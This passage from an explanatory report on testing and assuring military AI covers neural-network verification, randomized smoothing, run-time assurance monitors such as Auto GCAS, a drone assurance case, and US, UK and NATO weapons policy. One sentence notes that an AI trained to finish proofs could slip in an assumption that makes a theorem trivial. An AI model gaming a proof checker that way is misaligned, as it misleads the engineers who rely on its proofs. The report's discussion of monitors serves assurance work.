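| VGGNet-16, an image classifier from 2014 | 138 million | The label of one picture stays the same when between one pixel and all of them change slightly |

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verifier solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This doesn't show that verifiers can handle 94% of the networks an army might buy, because researchers propose problems that they expect to be neither trivial nor hopeless. Only 18 of the problems involved the largest network, and the vision transformers were cut down to two or three layers because full-sized ones are too hard to verify.

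Verifiers can also give wrong answers. The organisers counted 955 incorrect or unsupported answers from one new entrant, mostly because of a late bug. They counted 94 from the fourth-placed verifier and one from the winner. Rounding causes some disagreements, since a verifier may calculate with exact numbers while the network runs on a chip that rounds them. For the drone, engineers would have to verify the compressed network as it runs on the small processor, because a proof about the original network does not apply to it.

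The sets of inputs that verifiers check are often tiny as well. One benchmark concerns indoor robots that recognise objects while their cameras move. The verifiers have to prove that the label stays the same when the camera shifts by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A drone in flight moves much further than that between frames.

### Certified robustness

Certified robustness guarantees that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's label, so it also rules out attacks that gradient methods fail to find. Developers can train networks to be easier to certify, but this lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small pictures into ten classes. One network labels 83.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the verifier can certify 66.0% against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. A network trained for changes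 of up to 8/255 labels 57.2% correctly, and the verifier can certify 35.5%.

Networks too large for these methods can use randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed into a practical method in 2019. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and has the model label them all. The most common label becomes the answer. If most noisy copies get the label "tank", a small change to the original picture cannot alter the answer, because noisy copies of the changed picture would look almost the same.

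If *σ* is the strength of the noise and *p* is the share of noisy copies that the model labels "tank", no change smaller than

radius = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

Suppose the drone's software makes 299 noisy copies of an image, with *σ* set to 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the model labels all of them "tank". By the zero-failure formula, testers can be 95% confident that *p* is at least 99%. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The guarantee does not cover turning even one pixel from black to white, because a colour pixel has three values and the change is √3, or 1.73. If an attacker spread a change of 1.16 evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each value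 would move by 0.003, less than one of the 256 brightness levels. A printed patch or a cage over the turret would change the picture by far more than the radius allows.

A larger *σ* gives a larger radius, but the noise soon hides the tank. Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct label at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of a standard set of photographs. The method is also slow. The drone's processor would have to run the model almost 7,500 times a second to certify 25 frames of video a second with 299 copies of each.

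### Proving conventional software: HACMS

Formal proof has gone furthest with hand-written software. The best-known military example is DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012 and used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends the programme to testers as a resource on formal verification.

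Before the programme, attackers could have taken over the helicopter fairly easily. Its new software relied on seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps programs apart and controls which of them can communicate. Researchers in Australia had already proved that seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of code did what its specification required. In 2015 a red team had six weeks and unrestricted access to a part of the helicopter's computer system that handled non-essential work such as the camera. The team could disrupt that part but could not break out of it to reach the flight controls.

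The red team's failure, like any failed attack, is weak evidence by itself. The proof makes the evidence much stronger because it rules out whole classes of attack, including ones the team never tried. The proof still depends on the processor working as its makers describe and on the engineers having set up the permitted connections correctly.

The drone could use the same approach as HACMS, although HACMS included no proofs about learned behaviour. Engineers could prove that the vehicle recogniser cannot write to the flight controls, so an attacker who took over the recogniser could not crash the drone. The recogniser could still misclassify a bus as a tank, because the proof would not cover its accuracy.

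### How run-time assurance works

Engineers don't have to prove that a complex controller is safe if something simpler can stop it in time. Run-time assurance adds a simple, trusted monitor that overrides the complex controller when a safety limit is about to be crossed. It also needs a backup manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and climbing. Several times a second, the system goes through the same steps:

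1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft will be a moment later if it follows that command.
3. The monitor calculates whether the backup manoeuvre, started from there, would still keep the aircraft within its limits.
4. If it would, the command goes through. If not, the backup manoeuvre takes over until the danger has passed.

If the backup manoeuvre is available now, and the monitor passes only commands that leave it available, then it will always be available. This safety proof does not depend on how the complex controller works, so developers can retrain the controller without repeating the proof, as long as the aircraft, the monitor and the backup manoeuvre stay the same.

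Suppose the drone is descending at 20 metres per second. The backup manoeuvre starts 0.2 seconds after the monitor takes over and accelerates the drone upwards at 10 metres per second squared. The drone loses 20 × 0.2 = 4 metres before the manoeuvre starts and 20² ÷ (2 × 10) = 20 metres during it, for a total of 24 metres. With a 10-metre margin, the monitor has to take over at 34 metres above the ground. But if a heavy load halves the upward acceleration, the drone needs 44 metres and crashes even though the monitor works as designed, because the proof holds only for a lighter drone.

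### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used a run-time assurance system, the automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), on its F-16s since 2014. Flying a working aircraft into the ground has been the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots, who can lose consciousness or become disoriented in hard turns. Auto GCAS compares the predicted flight path with a stored map of the terrain. When a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot.

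According to published counts, Auto GCAS had saved about a dozen pilots and almost as many aircraft by the early 2020s. In 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the jet out of its dive. Each "save" is a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is hard to dispute when the pilot was unconscious. The counts do not give a success rate, because they leave out crashes the system failed to prevent and times when it took over unnecessarily.

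Unnecessary takeovers matter because pilots switch off a system that interferes with their flying. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked avoiding harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions, so the system waits until almost the last moment to take over. A monitor on a drone flown by a learned controller could take over earlier, because the controller would not switch it off for interfering. But an early takeover can ruin a low-level attack or make the drone an easier target.

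Newer monitors intervene gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe one that mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

command sent to the aircraft = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command.

*λ* is 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit, which gives the pilot full control, and rises towards 1 as the aircraft approaches one. The team tested this on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that also carries AI agents, in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on height, g-force and position, and the monitor prevented it every time. Even if the scenarios were independent, this would demonstrate a reliability of only about 81% at 95% confidence. The case for the monitor therefore rests mostly on the mathematics, and the flights mainly check that its model of the aircraft is accurate enough.

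A good way to test any monitor is to pair it with a controller that tries to cause the failures it should prevent. For example, the drone's testers could replace its learned steering with a program that always tries to crash, then look for a crash that the monitor fails to prevent. This tests the monitor much harder than normal flying, in which it might not have to act for weeks.

Run-time assurance depends on measurements that an enemy may be able to corrupt. If jamming shifts a drone's estimated position by a kilometre, the monitor will compare its path with the wrong hills. The backup manoeuvre also has to be safe in every situation where the monitor may use it. Stopping, for example, was not safe for the 30 drone boats that idled together in 2025.

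### The specification gap

Nobody can write "this is a tank" as a formula over pixels. If engineers had such a formula, they could use it as the recogniser instead of training a network. Collision avoidance can be written as a formula because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and a collision is a distance below 500 feet. Christensen and colleagues even had a table with the right answer for every entry. No such table could exist for pictures, since even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions.

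Researchers therefore prove properties that substitute for correctness. One benchmark for object detectors checks whether the detector still finds the same object with at least one box after any small change to a given picture. This property is useful, but a detector that consistently labels a bus "tank" can also have it. Researchers can exclude such cases by counting only pictures whose correct labels they know. The share of pictures certified is then a score on a test set, with the usual problems of sampling and distribution shift.

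Some broader properties of a recogniser can be written as formulas. Testers could require that no change to the pixels outside a vehicle's box alters its label, which would rule out the reliance on background that Shaya found in radar recognisers. But a verifier would have to account for every possible value of thousands of pixels, a much larger set of inputs than current verifiers can usually handle, and most trained recognisers would probably fail the requirement.

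A similar gap exists between the real world and the model used in the proof. In another benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The researchers could not describe every possible image of a taxiway, so they trained a second network to generate images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. A proof about the two networks together covers every image the second network can generate. If it never generates a wet taxiway at sunset, the proof does not cover that case, and only testing with real images can reveal the omission.

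Nobody has stated, even in words, what some military AI systems are for. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, complain of a "seeming inability to clearly specify the precise intended application of AI systems". The problem is worst for general-purpose language models, such as the one in the brigade agent, because nobody can write a formula that defines a sensible order.

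The Department of Defense's guidebook acknowledges that formal verification may not suit complex interactions with the physical world and that it requires expensive experts and tools. One benefit it cites is that writing a precise specification exposes vague or conflicting requirements, and a programme gets this benefit even if it never finishes a proof.

### Proofs written by AI

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of hard theorems. This reduces the effort of producing a proof, which used to be the main obstacle to verifying conventional software. The proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 20 person-years, and few programmes could have put that much work into every component. A small, separate program checks each step of the AI's proof, so nobody has to trust the AI. AI should also make it easier to repair a proof after an update, which matters to armed forces that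 change their software every month.

AI can also write the verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. Its developers created it in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Vibecheck is not on the organisers' list of tools that gave incorrect answers, but most verifiers still do not supply proofs that others can check. The organisers want to require such proofs eventually. Even with a better verifier, the number of splits still grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case.

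Making proofs easier to produce does not narrow the specification gap. An AI can prove that a model of the drone never flies below 30 metres, but engineers still have to find out whether the real drone climbs as fast as the model when it carries a heavy load. They also have to read the statement that the AI proved, because an AI trained to finish proofs could add an assumption that makes the theorem trivial, such as a maximum descent rate of zero, and the checking program would still accept the proof.

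## From test evidence to the decision to field

Simulations, flight tests, proofs and tests on labelled images each cover part of what a weapon does. Before an army fields the weapon, someone has to decide whether the combined evidence is strong enough. An assurance case, which links claims to evidence through an argument, helps that person see where the evidence might be insufficient.

### A short assurance case for the drone

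The drone's most serious error would be causing its crew to attack a civilian vehicle. Its testers' top claim might be that in daylight and over open country, crews using this version of the drone will attack fewer than one in 10,000 of the civilian vehicles it films. Three sub-claims support this claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model labels fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a tank | No false labels on 2,995 different civilian vehicles in the independent test set | Vehicles in the war zone look different |
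| Crews reject at least nine in ten false labels | 29 crews each met one planted false label during a long shift, and all 29 rejected it | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| The drone shows labels only in the listed conditions | A proof that the software hides labels outside the height limits; flight trials of its checks for smoke and darkness | The software cannot detect every change in conditions |

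If the model mislabels at most one civilian vehicle in 1,000 and crews let through at most one in ten of those false labels, the crews will attack at most 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of civilian vehicles, or one in 10,000. Each test result supports its limit with 95% confidence, so testers can be at least 90% confident that both limits hold. The case needs the third sub-claim because nobody measured either error rate in smoke or at dusk.

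The weakest step is the multiplication, which assumes that crews catch the model's real errors as often as the planted ones. A "tank" label planted on a bread van is easy to catch. The model is more likely to mislabel a lorry with a long pipe on its roof, seen through haze, which the crew may also take for a tank. Suppose half of the model's false labels are obvious, and crews catch all of those but only half of the rest. They then let through 25% of false labels instead of 10%, and the limit becomes one in 4,000.

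Testers could instead show crews the model's real errors, but there are none to show if the model gave no false labels on 2,995 vehicles. They might collect some by running it in worse weather or lowering the score threshold for reporting a tank.

Even with a sound case, the commander must decide whether to field the drone. A drone that films 500 civilian vehicles a day could cause a wrongful attack every 20 days and stay roughly within the claim. Fifty such drones could cause two or three a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests have not shown that. A drone that never reported a tank would also satisfy the claim, so the army needs a second case to show that the drone finds tanks.

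### Re-testing, monitoring and expiry

Because an assurance case links each claim to its evidence, testers can use it to work out what they have to repeat after a change.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that probably still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model | Results on labelled vehicles; the crew trial, if the new errors look different | Proof about the height limits |
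| The army fits a new camera | Results on labelled vehicles; checks for smoke and darkness | Proof about the height limits |
| Crews get a new display | The crew trial | Results on labelled vehicles |
| The drone moves to another country | Results on labelled vehicles; the crew trial | Proof about the height limits |

After retraining, testers usually start with regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has got worse. For the drone, these should include every picture that an earlier version got wrong. Developers soon learn what is in such a set, so testers also need new vehicles. To support the same claim from scratch for each monthly version, they would need about 36,000 new civilian vehicles a year. A programme with less data may do better to update the model less often than its developers would like.

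Monitoring in service has to detect unplanned changes, which is hard because nobody in a war records what each vehicle actually was. Analysts could recheck a random sample of recorded video. If the false-label rate had risen from one in 1,000 to one in 100, a sample of 300 civilian vehicles would have a 95% chance of containing at least one false label. At the old rate the chance would still be 26%, so a single false label is a reason to check more video before grounding the drones. Crews' rejections and the model's scores are easier to collect, and a sudden change in either is a useful warning. But neither will reveal mistakes that the model and the crew both make, such as taking a bus for a tank.

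An expiry date on test evidence is a backstop for whatever monitoring misses. Without one, the evidence counts as valid until somebody declares a change. Richard and colleagues list this among eight assumptions that they think AI agents weaken. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would make each official verification of an autonomous weapon or AI capability valid for three years and extend the same status to any "substantially similar variant". Three years might suit a base-defence system that rarely changes, but it is far too long for a drone whose opponents change their methods within weeks. The bill would also leave officials to judge whether a retrained model is substantially similar to the old one.

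### What DoD Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense sets out its rules for fielding such weapons in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find, track and rank them. The notional drone is semi-autonomous because its crew decides whether to fire. It would become autonomous if its makers added a mode in which it attacked any tank it found after losing its radio link, because choosing a type of tank in advance does not count as selecting a target.

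Both kinds of system must pass realistic developmental and operational tests, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them or whether a central office oversees them. The tests must account for an enemy who adapts, check for unexpected behaviour, and confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the system with new data. After the first operational test, any change needs enough testing to show that it has not degraded critical safety features.

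Testers must also look for new "operating states", and a change in how the system moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system. This wording suits hand-written software better than a trained model. After a bad retraining, the drone might mislabel buses while still searching, tracking and returning as before, so a tester who looked only for new states would miss the error.

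Most autonomous weapons also need two senior reviews.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Testing | Plans to establish reliability under realistic conditions | Tests under those conditions, and proof that developers can correct faults quickly |
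| Human judgment | A design that allows it | A demonstration that the interface, training and tactics allow it |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |
| Monitoring | No separate requirement | A system for detecting changes in the environment, data and use |

An approved weapon needs new reviews only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside the original approval.

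The directive sets no numerical standard. It requires testing to match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, and designers to reduce such engagements to "acceptable levels". A single number for every weapon would make little sense, since a jammer does less harm than a missile. But the directive would allow reviewers to accept either one wrongful attack per 10,000 civilian vehicles or one per 100. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds.

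Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. Patriot's automatic mode seems to qualify, although a battery in that mode shot down the US Navy F/A-18 in 2003. Exempt weapons must still pass the tests. The directive applies only to weapons, so it excludes the brigade agent even if officers order strikes on its advice.

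The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the Pentagon must now notify Congress within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The waiver clause covers the reviews but does not mention the testing rules.

### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide. Congress may learn of a revision before the public does, because the Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days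 of any change.

Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that he feared the department would change its policy too fast to think through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. The investigations after the Patriot shootings are a reason for caution, since the Army also wanted a reliable weapon and still took Patriot to war with faults that its own exercises had exposed.

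The 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander might exercise by choosing when and where to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. It does not require a human operator in the loop, although a defence official told the same outlet that it keeps one there. Testers need to know whether a crew will approve each shot or a commander will approve only the mission, because the two arrangements need different trials. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions and points to a wider lack of agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

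### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress may write much of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defence bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that this version would put the review process and testing criteria into statute and require weapons to record how they select targets. It would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Testers would probably gain most from the near misses, which are more common than disasters. Before 2003, Patriot's near misses with friendly aircraft were known mainly through anecdotes.

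The committee's text largely follows the Coons–Reed bill. As introduced, that bill would also have the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering verify each system, alone before development and in consultation with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The Under Secretary, who already oversees the Pentagon's AI office and its developmental test staff, would thus become the drone's main approver. The current directive divides the decision among more officials.

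The Coons–Reed bill would extend reviews to "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, which might cover the brigade agent. But the bill's exceptions include systems that are not weapons, so the Pentagon could argue that the agent is exempt.

The bill was not yet law on 8 December, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate each released a version that day and that differences remained. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on the operational test office's deputy directors and annual reports, on regional test hubs, and on an alternative test pathway for some programmes. Negotiators may have altered or dropped the Senate committee's rules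 on autonomous weapons, so those rules are best read as a proposal.

An earlier law requires a standard way to assess the AI models that the Pentagon uses. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the method is due in June 2027 and the first assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. A major system is one with at least 500 users a year. An agent that serves a single headquarters could have fewer users than that and still influence more strikes than an office chatbot with thousands of users.

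### Cuts to the operational test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to drop any work that the law did not require or that other offices duplicated, and to cut its civilian staff. The plan left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

The Pentagon's case rests on speed and duplication as well as money. Each military service has its own operational testers, so a central office that reviews their plans can seem to duplicate their work. Delaying a good drone by a year also leaves troops without it for that time. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum on AI says that "speed wins" and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

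Senator Reed called the cuts to the Pentagon's central testing office reckless and damaging to oversight. The services' own testers work for the organisations that want the weapons, whereas the central office reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense. Its staff can object to a weak test without permission from the service buying the weapon.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, examined the effects. The office shortened its list of programmes in 2025, for several reasons, and restructured its oversight. GAO raised three matters for Congress to consider:

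- whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track and classified programmes
- whether the director's existing authority over staffing and leadership posts is enough for the oversight that Congress expects
- whether the Pentagon needs its own store of digital test data, in place of one that a contractor manages, and more secure workspace for classified programmes

The fast-track programmes matter most for AI. An army in a hurry would probably buy the drone that way. If the drone were not on the office's list, the directive's testing rules would still apply, but there might be nobody outside the service to check the results. The data store matters for re-testing because testers cannot compare a new model with an old one if they have lost the old results. The defence bill mentions a test repository, but an earlier draft from the House Armed Services Committee describes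 it as a list of test facilities, which would not preserve those results.

The Pentagon's argument about duplication has some merit, and a smaller office might do well if it concentrated on the riskiest weapons. The argument about money is weak, because $300 million is less than 0.03% of the $1.141 trillion that the defence bill would authorise. There is also little evidence of delay, since the office approved nearly all the test plans it reviewed in fiscal 2025, though negotiating the conditions may have taken time.

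Congress may soon also make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies, as the Senate committee's text proposes. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

Oversight of AI outside weapons has similar problems. The Pentagon adopted 64 lines of effort on responsible AI in 2022. In its October 2026 report on responsible AI, GAO found that the Pentagon's AI office had trouble with collaboration and staffing. It recommended that the office address its shortage of suitable staff and define roles and a meeting schedule for the forum where officials settle problems with responsible AI.

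### Britain and NATO

British forces have relied on written safety cases for decades, but the people who write them can overlook serious dangers. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe and gathered evidence to support that conclusion. The drone's testers could make the same mistake after a year without a reported error. One safeguard is to have a separate team attack the safety case, as a red team attacks the software.

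After that review, Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate the safety of military flying independently of the people who buy and operate the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence's main rulebook for AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), requires each major part of the ministry to name a senior officer responsible for its AI. The rulebook applies throughout defence, including to software that only advises. It would therefore cover the brigade agent, which the American directive on autonomous weapons leaves out. Britain has no close counterpart to an operational test office that reports to the legislature, so outsiders are less likely to learn how a system performed.

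NATO leaves the approval of weapons to its members. Its 2021 AI strategy commits them to test AI systems within defined uses throughout the systems' lives, and a 2024 revision called for an alliance-wide network for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Shared tests could save money, but a result from one country might not hold in another. If a Norwegian test centre approved a drone after trials over snow and fir trees, the Greek army would still need to test it with its own images and crews.

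### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol, and the United States, which is not, requires legal reviews under its own rules. The Department of Defense extends these reviews to modifications of existing weapons.

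A lawyer cannot properly review the legality of an armed drone without test results. International law forbids weapons that soldiers cannot direct at a specific military target, so the lawyer needs to know how often the drone mistakes a bus for a tank, and in which conditions. A drone that is accurate in open country but unreliable in towns might be lawful only with limits on where crews may use it. Retraining that changes the drone's error rate could also change the lawyer's conclusion, even if the aircraft and warhead stay the same.

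Article 36 does not prescribe a test method or error rate. It also does not require states to publish their reviews, and few do. A favourable review is a weaker finding than a good result in an operational test, because a weapon can be lawful and still work badly.

### China and Russia

China and Russia are both parties to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds them. In a 2022 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China listed five features that together make such a weapon unacceptable: it is lethal, it is fully autonomous, people cannot stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it keeps learning beyond human expectations. Russia has argued at the same talks that existing international law is sufficient. These are diplomatic positions and reveal little about how Chinese or Russian testers work.

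Neither government appears to publish reports on how its systems performed, or testing rules as detailed as the American ones. Their forces may test thoroughly in secret or hardly test at all. American officials who want faster fielding often point to competition with China, but too little information is public to show whether China fields systems any faster by testing less.
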